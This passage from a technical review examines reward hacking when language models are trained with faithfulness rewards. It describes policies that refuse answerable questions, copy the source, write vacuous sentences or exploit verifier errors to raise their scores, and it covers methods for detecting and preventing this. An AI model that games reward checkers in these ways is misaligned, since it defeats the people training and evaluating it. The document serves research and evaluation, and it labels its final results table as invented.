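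A KL penalty does little to discourage refusals because the starting model already writes them. A refusal scores 1.0 if the checker accepts it, while the average answer scored 0.87 before training. With β = 0.04, the best possible policy would multiply the refusal's probability relative to an average answer by exp(0.13 / 0.04), or about 26. Training fell far short of that increase on ASQA. On ELI5 and ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, the KL-trained Qwen models declined between 44% and 76% of the questions. The two Llama models instead copied more than before on every collection.

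The copy penalty reduced copying as intended, but a refusal can now score higher than a copied answer. A fully supported answer that consists entirely of copied text scores 1 − 0.071, or 0.929, while "The passages do not contain the answer" still scores 1.0 if the checker accepts it, because it copies nothing. Across all models and collections, 47.2% of the 3,821 refusals under this penalty were for questions that the passages answered at least in part.

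Each penalty was tested at only one strength, with one training run per model. Pham and colleagues argue that no other KL strength would remove the shortcuts, because the best policy favours whatever raises R for any β above zero, and a larger β shrinks the legitimate gain along with the shortcut. They are right about the direction of the incentive, but only more training runs could show whether another strength would give a better compromise.

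### Adding a reward for the task

A reward for correct answers is hard to earn with empty text or a refusal, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a model can reach a correct answer through unsupported reasoning. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studied models that reason step by step over supplied passages. It calls a step faithful if its claims are supported by the passages or follow from them by valid deduction. Of the human-annotated reasoning traces that contained an unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. A reward based only on the answer would reinforce those unfaithful steps too.

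Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained with GRPO, using one of two rewards. The first measured only the word overlap (F1) between the model's final answer and the correct one. The second also included the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter model that labels each reasoning step as faithful or unfaithful. Two larger language models then judged the faithfulness of the trained models' reasoning steps.

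| Model | Reward | F1, logic questions | F1, multi-passage questions | Faithfulness, Qwen judge | Faithfulness, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Untrained | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answer | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 8B | Untrained | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answer | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

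Rewarding only the answer made the smallest model much more accurate but less faithful. Adding the step reward more than reversed the loss in faithfulness and improved accuracy a little further. The pattern was similar but weaker in the 8B model. The 4B model lost no faithfulness under the answer reward, and adding the step reward raised its faithfulness by only about another point.

The judges are not fully independent of the training signal. The step labeller learned from labels that language models agreed on, including the same Qwen judge and a Gemma model of the same generation, so some of the rise in faithfulness may reflect their shared preferences. The F1 scores don't have this problem, and they rose in every case.

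In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) added faithfulness rewards to the training of a search agent, a model that alternates between reasoning and querying a search engine. The main reward was for exactly matching the correct answer. A second reward, with a weight of only 0.05, depended on whether the agent's reasoning made proper use of the documents it had just retrieved. The table gives averages over seven sets of questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

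| Reward | Exact match | Faithfulness to retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.431 | 0.608 |
| Both from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 |
| Faithfulness added after the first epoch | 0.447 | 0.697 |

In the last row, the faithfulness weight was zero for the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and then rose gradually over the next half epoch. Zhou and colleagues describe the version with both rewards from the start as hacking the faithfulness reward, because it ended with lower accuracy than the delayed version. The table supports a milder conclusion, since that version was as accurate as the agent trained without any faithfulness reward. It may just have explored fewer ways of searching early in training. Faithfulness weights above 0.05 did reduce accuracy, so the two rewards need careful balancing.

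The same model supplied the faithfulness reward and measured faithfulness afterwards, which probably inflates the trained agents' faithfulness scores. The gain in exact match is more trustworthy. Three repetitions of the delayed version scored between 0.442 and 0.446, all above the baseline.

Both experiments relied on questions with short, known answers. A summary or long explanation has no single correct string to match, so the designer needs a reference text or a judge of usefulness, like the relevance judge in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. A policy can exploit a judge's weaknesses too.

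### All-or-nothing rewards

If the reward is the share of supported statements, a model can offset an error by adding true statements. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. The policy answers from memory, and a language model compares the complete answer with passages from web pages. The reward is 0 if the language model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

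Chen and colleagues also hope to make the reward less sensitive to style, because small changes in phrasing can shift a graded score without making an answer more correct. Giving all accepted answers the same reward may have another advantage, because the best policy under a KL penalty then keeps their relative frequencies the same as in the starting model. With a graded score, trivial differences between good answers would keep influencing training.

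But an all-or-nothing reward still pushes the model to say less. Suppose the model starts out writing long answers 90% of the time and short ones 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts 5% of the long answers and 90% of the short ones. If the trained model gave only accepted answers, in their original proportions, two thirds would be short (0.09 / 0.135). Admitting ignorance also earns a reward of 1, which Chen and colleagues intend, because they want the model to abstain when it doesn't know.

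The table compares this reward with a continuous one based on VeriScore, the share of claims that the retrieved passages support. Each of the first two columns is an average over two test sets. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge answers to general requests.

| Model | Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
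| Qwen3-8B | Continuous reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Continuous reward | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Binary reward | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

Both rewards reduced errors in long answers, but the continuous one lowered the 8B model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. With that reward, its answers tended towards general statements and true but irrelevant ones. The binary reward mostly removed incorrect claims. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model trained with the binary reward abstained 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a guess, its accuracy was about the same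 as before training, so it could still produce the answers.

Neither a binary score nor a check for contradictions was enough alone. Converting VeriScore to 1 or 0 at a threshold of 0.5 still made the answers less useful. Rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicted also made them less useful, and led the model to add correct but less relevant statements. The best results came from judging the answer as a whole, with no partial credit.

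The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. In one set of tests, the policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers when β was 0.001, and tripling β prevented this. Both values are tiny next to a reward of 1, so the formula for the best policy would give almost the same result for each. The stronger penalty probably helped by slowing the policy's drift, so that training ended before the answers had shrunk. Chen and colleagues also stopped training when a model lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability. This is sensible, but it means those tests are not entirely independent evidence that the model kept its abilities.

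Luo and colleagues later trained models with both rewards as baselines for their own method, and found no clear advantage for the binary one. They used a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the continuous reward and 65.8 with the binary one. Llama-3.1-8B improved by more than 6 points with either reward, and the scores for the two rewards were within a point of each other on all four models in the main comparison. The combined score doesn't measure whether the claims answer the question, so these results don't contradict the AlpacaEval comparison.

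The verifier would have to change before the method could be applied to text written from a source. It checks only for contradictions, which is reasonable when a search may have missed the relevant page. But with a supplied source, it would accept invented details that the source doesn't mention, such as a cause for the cracks in the bridge. Requiring support from the source would fix this, but an answer copied entirely from the source would still earn a reward of 1.

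### Crediting only what the model writes

Judging sentences separately allows a more precise correction than judging whole answers. The simplest sentence-level support reward gives each supported sentence 1 and every other sentence 0, and the update treats each sentence according to its own score. But a sentence copied from the source still gets full credit. When Pham and colleagues trained four models this way, all four copied more than before on every question set.

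Their own method, Authored-Sentence Credit, adds two further tests. A sentence s earns

credit(s) = [copy share of s < 0.5] × [g(s, q) < κ] × φ(g(s, P))

Each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first condition excludes copied sentences. The second excludes vacuous ones, those that the checker g accepts from the question q alone. The last factor depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages P support the sentence:

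φ(p) = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln κ)

With κ = 0.5, a sentence gets no credit if p is 0.5 or less, and a credit of 1 only if p = 1. A sentence with p = 0.6 gets 1 − 0.511/0.693, or 0.26, and one with p = 0.9 gets 0.85. A simple threshold at 0.5 would give both the same credit, although the checker's confidence in the first is much lower.

The method then standardizes the credits of all the sentences in all eight answers to a question:

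advantage(s) = (credit(s) − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ come from sentence credits, whereas ordinary GRPO takes them from answer rewards. The table compares the two methods on an invented group of two answers. One answer has three supported sentences, and the other has two sentences, one of them supported.

| Answer | Sentence | GRPO advantage | Credit | Sentence-level advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
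| A | Copied | +1 | 0 | −0.68 |
| A | Vacuous | +1 | 0 | −0.68 |
| A | Grounded, p = 0.9 | +1 | 0.85 | +1.90 |
| B | Grounded, p = 0.6 | −1 | 0.26 | +0.12 |
| B | Unsupported | −1 | 0 | −0.68 |

A sentence that fails any test always ranks last, because it gets exactly 0 credit and no credit is below 0. All sentences then go through the same subtraction and division, which can't change their order. A failing sentence's advantage is negative whenever another sentence in the group earns credit. If none does, all the advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question.

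Deleting an unsupported sentence no longer raises the advantage of an answer's other sentences relative to the rest of the group. The marker that ends an answer gets an advantage of 0, so the method doesn't directly reward stopping early. But a supported sentence can have a negative advantage if its credit is below the group's average. The graded credit could also favour sentences that stay close to the source's wording, because checkers tend to be more confident about those.

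### Results for Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Llama models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on separate questions from those two collections and on three collections not used in training, for a total of 20 combinations of model and collection. All the methods below used the same KL penalty. The table averages the results over the five collections for two of the models. "Unsupported" is the share of authored sentences that a separate judge, Gemma-4-31B, rejected, and "supported" is the number of authored sentences per answer that a held-out checker accepted.

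| Model | Training | Unsupported | Supported | Copy share | Vacuous | Declined | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 28% | 5% | 97 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Share of supported sentences | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 32% | 23% | 83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 82% | 80% | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Sentence-level support | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 26% | 12% | 92 |
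| Qwen3.5-9B | Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 13% | 0% | 109 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 17.9% | 1.1 | 38% | 24% | 5% | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Share of supported sentences | 12.5% | 1.1 | 41% | 26% | 4% | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.4 | 16% | 30% | 7% | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence-level support | 10.7% | 1.0 | 43% | 23% | 4% | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Authored-Sentence Credit | 10.9% | 1.6 | 25% | 14% | 1% | 55 |

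Judged by error rate alone, the copy penalty would look best for Qwen, but Qwen declined four in five questions under that penalty. In all 20 combinations, Authored-Sentence Credit lowered the error rate, by a median of 38%, and increased the number of supported authored sentences, by a median of 46%. The number of unsupported authored sentences per answer also fell in 16 combinations, so adding safe sentences was only part of the reason the error rate fell.

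Pham and colleagues count a result as a shortcut if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rise by more than 3 points, or if answers shrink to less than 85% of their original length. None of the results for Authored-Sentence Credit met this definition, but 55 of the 60 results for the three other methods did. Some exceeded the limits only slightly. For instance, the sentence-level support reward typically raised copying by about 4 points.

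Human annotators confirmed the improvement in a setting where the starting model often made mistakes. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they checked one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the trained version. They found 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the trained model's, a reduction of about a quarter. The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the automatic judge may overstate its size, since it estimated a 38% reduction for the same model and collection.

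The benefit to the answer as a whole is less certain. Two language models compared complete answers and rated those from Authored-Sentence Credit about equal to the untrained models' answers, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. Answers from the copy penalty clearly did poorly in these comparisons, but Authored-Sentence Credit beat the plain sentence-level reward with win rates of only 51.5% and 51.1%. Human annotators preferred the answers from Authored-Sentence Credit in 22 of 75 pairs, preferred the untrained models' answers in 12, and called the rest ties, so the difference could be chance. They also preferred Authored-Sentence Credit's answers to those from the ordinary faithfulness reward, by 28 to 14.

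To find out which parts of the method matter, Pham and colleagues changed one at a time on Qwen3.5-9B:

- Without the copy test, the copy share rose to 33.3%, above the untrained model's 28.1%, and the number of supported authored sentences fell from 3.0 to 2.6 per answer.
- Without the vacuity test, the vacuous share rose from 13.3% to 19.1%. The error rate on ExpertQA doubled, from 3.7% to 7.5%.
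- With one advantage for the whole answer, the model wrote slightly more supported sentences (3.3), but its error rate rose on four of the five collections.
- With a simple threshold in place of the graded credit, the error rate rose on all five collections, by less than a point each time.

The copy test has the clearest effect. The result for graded credit is weaker because two training runs of the complete method differed by as much as 1.1 points on a single collection, although its consistent direction is some evidence in favour of graded credit.

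A policy could pass the copy test by copying just under half the words of each sentence or by paraphrasing closely, but there was little sign of either. After training, 9.2% of authored sentences had a copy share between 0.4 and 0.5, down from 11.3%. Close paraphrases that the test can't detect also became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. They still count as authored, so a model that is more capable or trained for longer might exploit this. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and each baseline had only one run per model.

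The method also makes models answer when they should decline. It rewards grounded sentences and has no separate reward for a justified refusal. As mentioned earlier, the trained models answered questions that the untrained models had rightly declined. The judge marked 5.5% of the authored sentences in these new answers as unsupported. Most of the sentences reported what the passages did contain, which was not what the user had asked for. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a reward for justified refusals, but have not tested one.

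### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Remedy | What it discourages | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Text the starting model would almost never write | Shortcuts the starting model already takes, such as refusals |
| Copy penalty | Verbatim copying | Empty sentences, refusals and close paraphrase |
| Task reward | Answers without the requested information | Unsupported reasoning, unless a faithfulness reward accompanies it |
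| All-or-nothing reward | Hiding an error among true statements | Short answers, refusals and copying |
| Sentence-level support | Reinforcing an unsupported sentence because its neighbours are supported | Copying and some empty sentences |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | Copied, vacuous and unsupported sentences | Close paraphrase and answers where a refusal would be right |

The choice also depends on what readers need. A copy test would be a mistake in a system meant to quote contracts or drug labels, but an all-or-nothing reward for support might suit it well. For short questions with known answers, a task reward is the most direct protection against empty text.

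None of these remedies makes the checker more accurate. If a checker wrongly accepts a sentence in the model's own words, that sentence earns credit under every support-based reward in the table. Wrong rejections do the most damage under an all-or-nothing reward or a metric that keeps only the lowest sentence score. A task reward helps somewhat because it uses information that the checker doesn't.

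The vacuity test may also happen to protect against one kind of checker error. Several checkers gave high scores to stock phrases such as "the document discusses" whatever the source contained. A checker with that weakness would probably also accept the phrase when given only the question, so the sentence would receive no credit. Pham and colleagues didn't test this. The vacuity test wouldn't catch errors that depend on the source's wording, such as accepting the summary that turns cracks in two of the bridge's five supports into cracks in all five. That sentence has a copy share of 0.42 and doesn't follow from a question about the bridge, so with the checker's score of 0.91 it would receive a credit of 0.86.

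## Telling a real gain in faithfulness from a gamed one

A rising reward shows that the checker accepts the policy's text more often, but not why. If the same checker evaluates the trained model, better grounding, more copying and new checker errors all look like the same improvement.

The table shows this, averaged over all 20 combinations of model and question set that Pham and colleagues tested. R is the share of sentences that the training checker marked as supported. A language model judge supplied the win rates. The last column is the share of the reference answer that the model's answer covers.

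| Training | R | Win rate against the untrained model | Reference answer covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | | 45.0% |
| Share of supported sentences | 92.7 | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| Copy penalty | 90.2 | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| Sentence-level support | 92.2 | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 90.6 | 51.0% | 46.8% |

The copy penalty and Authored-Sentence Credit differ by only 0.4 points of R, yet one reduced the answers' coverage by nearly a third and the other slightly increased it. The method with the highest R made answers worse on both other measures.

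### Checkers that played no part in training

A held-out checker scores the same text as the training checker but isn't used to compute the reward. If a policy has learned to use a phrase that only the training checker wrongly accepts, the held-out checker's score won't rise with the reward.

A gain on a second checker is stronger evidence when that checker differs more from the one used in training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used a fast version of VeriScore as the reward and the original for the final evaluation. The researchers call this partial evidence against overfitting to one judge. It is only partial because both versions work in much the same way. Pham and colleagues went further by including two held-out checkers, AlignScore and the Gemma judge, from outside the training checker's MiniCheck family. They also used a held-out checker from within that family. The trained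 models' own sentences were supported more often than the untrained models' in all 20 combinations according to the held-out MiniCheck checker, and in 19 according to AlignScore.

Even judges from different companies can make the same mistakes, so a second judge's approval adds less evidence of a real gain than it seems to. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several language models whether a summary was attributable to its article, and compared their answers with human labels for 7,793 summaries. The models matched the labels 70% to 74% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other in 89% of cases. If each matches the labels 72% of the time, both must be wrong in over a fifth of cases, compared with only 8% if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors are probably mistakes in the human labels, since the human raters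 agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

More fundamentally, a held-out checker can't reveal a shortcut that produces text the source supports. If a model copies its answer from the source, additional checkers will also give it a high score.

### What metric and reward-model researchers can learn from each other

Gehrmann argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job, since both score the quality of generated text, but that researchers in each field rarely read the other's work. Citations from one field to the other make up less than 10% of the total. One result is that researchers use large general models where a small specialized one might do better. On the attribution task, a metric trained on similar human labels correlated at 0.59 with the human judgments, compared with 0.50 for the best language model.

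A second experiment had more mixed results. CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, picked the better of two hard-to-separate Chinese translations 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For translations from Chinese into English, it was right only 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. Specialized metrics are worth testing as rewards, but they aren't reliably better than GPT-4o.

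Metrics researchers also distinguish between ranking systems and ranking individual outputs. A checker can rank ten summarizers correctly on average while often misjudging which of two summaries of the same article is better. GRPO and DPO learn from comparisons between outputs for the same input, so a designer should test a checker on those comparisons before using it as a reward. Gehrmann also recommends checking calibration (whether a score of 0.9 means the same thing for different texts) and cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict the quality of the trained model better than its average results do.

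Gehrmann nevertheless opposes merging the two fields, because of Goodhart's law. Researchers can share methods and data for building checkers, but they shouldn't evaluate a model with the same checker they used to reward it.

### Separating verifier failure from gaps in the goal

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their rubric experiments to tell these two problems apart. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, then judged the answers. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong one agreed on 92% of both.

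To detect verifier failure, they gave the panel the same answers and the same rubrics as the training verifier, so any difference in the scores had to come from the verdicts. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and computed

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

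The weights come from the rubric. With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 63% to 75% on science questions and also rose on medical questions, as described earlier. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 19% and 28%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on medical questions with the weak verifier.

A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy is learning to exploit errors. Suppose a verifier wrongly credits 20 new criteria by chance at each check. If the policy also satisfies 80 new criteria, the rate is 20%. If real progress then slows to 20 new criteria, the rate rises to 50%, although errors are no more common. Ruling this out requires other evidence from the study. The weak verifier's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, which random errors at a constant rate wouldn't cause. On HealthBench, a separate set of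 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the verifier treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or an answer that matched only in topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but with nearly the same proportion of each type. The researchers take this as a sign that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics, not from one model's peculiarities. However, OpenAI made both verifiers, so their common origin could also explain the similarity.

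To find gaps in the rubric, they had the panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without. For the medical model trained with the strong verifier, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content.

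The stronger verifier cut the decline in overall quality by more than half on medical questions and by about four fifths on science questions. But when judges had no rubric, none of the four trained models beat its starting model, and the best won only 37.6% of comparisons. Each result comes from one training run, and all the judges were language models.

The study also offers a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. The researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write as if it had seen the rubric. It closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward.

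*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in the verifier, so researchers know which exploit to look for and can test whether a detection method finds it.

### What carries over to entailment rewards

The panel method transfers easily. Several held-out judges can review the sentences that the training checker accepts, and the share that all of them reject estimates how much of the reward comes from checker errors. The exploitation rate needs adapting because it depends on identifying newly credited criteria, which is possible when a rubric stays the same throughout training. An answer's sentences change from one version of the policy to the next, so the nearest equivalent is the share of all accepted sentences that every judge rejects.

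The three types of error also have counterparts in entailment checkers, which can accept a sentence when the source supports only part of it, fill a gap with background knowledge, or accept a phrase like "the document discusses" because it fits any document.

The gap in the goal pushes the policy in a different direction under an entailment reward than under a rubric, so a researcher who watched only for growing length would miss the usual shortcuts. The rubric warning sign based on the policy's own probabilities has no obvious counterpart here, because the policy already has the source in its prompt and there is no separate list of criteria to remove.

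### Companion measures

Measures of what the reward ignores can reveal shortcuts that no checker will flag. Each of them can also change for a harmless reason.

| Measure | Change that suggests gaming | Possible harmless reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy share | Rises | The user wants exact wording |
| Words per answer | Fall | The original answers were padded |
| Vacuous share | Rises | Answers now begin by restating the question |
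| Refusals | Rise | The source doesn't contain the answer |
| Supported sentences or facts per answer | Fall | The question needs only one fact |
| Reference facts covered | Fall | The reference list includes minor details |

These measures work best together, because checking only the share of copied text would not have flagged the Llama model that ended up writing "A song was released." Ladhak and colleagues' control line shows how much faithfulness to expect from a given amount of copied text.

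It is safer to set the limits for acceptable changes before seeing the results, then check whether the conclusion depends on them. Pham and colleagues chose a margin of 3 points, but their finding that Authored-Sentence Credit takes no shortcut holds for any margin from 1 to 10.

A companion measure becomes less useful once it is part of the reward, as copy share is in Authored-Sentence Credit. Pham and colleagues therefore recounted the copied sentences with a stricter limit of 0.4. The trained models still copied a smaller share of their sentences than the untrained models did in every combination.

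### Human ratings and whole-answer comparisons

None of these measures directly shows whether an answer is useful. That requires comparing whole answers, ideally without knowing which model wrote them. Pham and colleagues had language models judge each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. They also fixed the judging instructions before using them on any trained model's answers, and tested the instructions on untrained models' answers to make sure they favoured neither copied text nor padding.

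People are better judges of usefulness, but small differences take many ratings to detect. If readers prefer the new model's answers 55% of the time, a study needs about 780 comparisons without ties for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The 75 pairs that human annotators compared for Authored-Sentence Credit could only have revealed a large difference. People can also be misled, and Gehrmann cites research in which reinforcement learning produced errors that were harder for humans to spot.

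Human ratings of support are most informative when the same people rate answers from before and after training, because raters can be much stricter than the checker even before training, as they were in the study by Roit and colleagues.

### How public benchmarks treat unhelpful answers

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding gives a model a document and a request that needs a long answer. In the current version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge whether the document supports every claim in the response. A response with even one unsupported claim fails. The two models also judge whether the response sufficiently addresses the request, and one that doesn't counts as inaccurate even if the document supports every claim. For example, if a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, the response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted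 its revenue" is insufficient because it doesn't give the reasons.

This rule removes the reward for refusals and very vague answers. But it is pass-or-fail, so a response that barely passes scores the same as a much more informative one. Another benchmark in the same suite, for questions about images, is stricter. Annotators list the essential facts for each question, and a response counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing.

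The judges also make many errors. The published rates imply that, on 320 responses with human labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 35 of the 68 ungrounded responses and rejected 42 of the 252 grounded ones, while GPT-5 accepted 22 ungrounded responses and rejected 69 grounded ones. A small lead on the leaderboard may therefore reflect the judges' errors as much as better grounding.

Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software, has models summarize more than 7,700 articles for its leaderboard. Vectara's own checker, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, but the leaderboard also reports each model's answer rate and average summary length. The prompt limits summaries to 20% of the article's length and sets no minimum.

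The two leaderboards can rank the same models differently. Suppose one model answers 100 requests and makes unsupported claims in ten of them, while another declines 20 of the same requests and makes unsupported claims in four of the remaining 80. Under the FACTS rule, the first scores 90% and the second 76%, assuming the refusals are disqualified. Vectara's rule counts only answered requests, so their hallucination rates are 10% and 5%, and the second looks better. Its refusals show up in its answer rate of 80%, and at launch Vectara left models with answer rates below 95% out of its main comparison.

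An earlier version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* scored models only on the 831 of 1,000 documents that every model had summarized. A model couldn't improve its relative position by declining hard documents, but each refusal removed that document from every model's score.

Neither leaderboard penalizes copying. Vectara acknowledged on a 2023 version of its *Hallucination Leaderboard* page that a system that only copied and pasted would have no hallucinations. Vectara has also released an open version of HHEM, so developers can optimize against a checker closely related to the one that ranks them, which is the situation Deutsch and colleagues warned about.

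### Reading a results table

Suppose a team trains five versions of a question-answering model, each with a different reward based on the same checker. The supplied passages contain the answers to all the test questions, and users want explanations, not quotations. In the invented results below, a held-out judge counted the supported and unsupported sentences, and readers compared 200 pairs of answers for each version without knowing which model wrote them. "Own" sentences are those the model didn't copy.

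| Measure | Untrained | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, training checker | 86% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| R, held-out judge | 85% | 95% | 94% | 85% | 92% | 92% |
| Own supported sentences per answer | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Own unsupported sentences per answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Copy share | 30% | 68% | 11% | 30% | 29% | 31% |
| Vacuous share | 20% | 19% | 61% | 21% | 18% | 20% |
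| Questions declined | 6% | 1% | 47% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Words per answer | 86 | 42 | 31 | 87 | 85 | 58 |
| Readers prefer it to the untrained model | | 33% | 27% | 46% | 58% | 50% |

Model A has the highest reward, and almost all of the gain also appears in the held-out judge's scores, so the text is faithful. But the improvement comes from copying. The model's copy share has more than doubled, its answers are half as long, and it writes only a quarter as many supported sentences of its own.

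Model B copies less than the untrained model, so a test that checks only for copying would pass it. It declines nearly half the questions, although the passages contain the answers to all of them, and most of its own supported sentences are empty.

The companion measures for Model C have barely changed, so it hasn't taken a shortcut. But its score from the held-out judge hasn't improved at all, which points to checker errors. The next step is to read a sample of the sentences that the training checker accepts and the held-out judge rejects. If many of them share a phrase or a type of mistake, the policy has probably learned to exploit it. If people find that the sentences are supported, the held-out judge is wrong.

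Model D's gain looks real. It still writes three sentences of its own per answer, but half as many of them are unsupported, and little else has changed. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error on the readers' preference is about 7 points, so 58% is only just distinguishable from a tie. A second training run would be worthwhile before the team relies on the result.

Model E has the same two values of R as Model D, but it reached them by writing less. Its answers average 0.6 fewer supported sentences and 0.4 fewer unsupported ones than the untrained model's. Only a tenth of its sentences are unsupported. Cutting sentences at random would have left that share at a fifth, so the model either drops the riskier sentences or writes the rest more faithfully. The change is an improvement if an unsupported sentence does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a supported one does good. That is likely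 when the question is about drug doses, but less likely when the reader wants a broad introduction to a subject.
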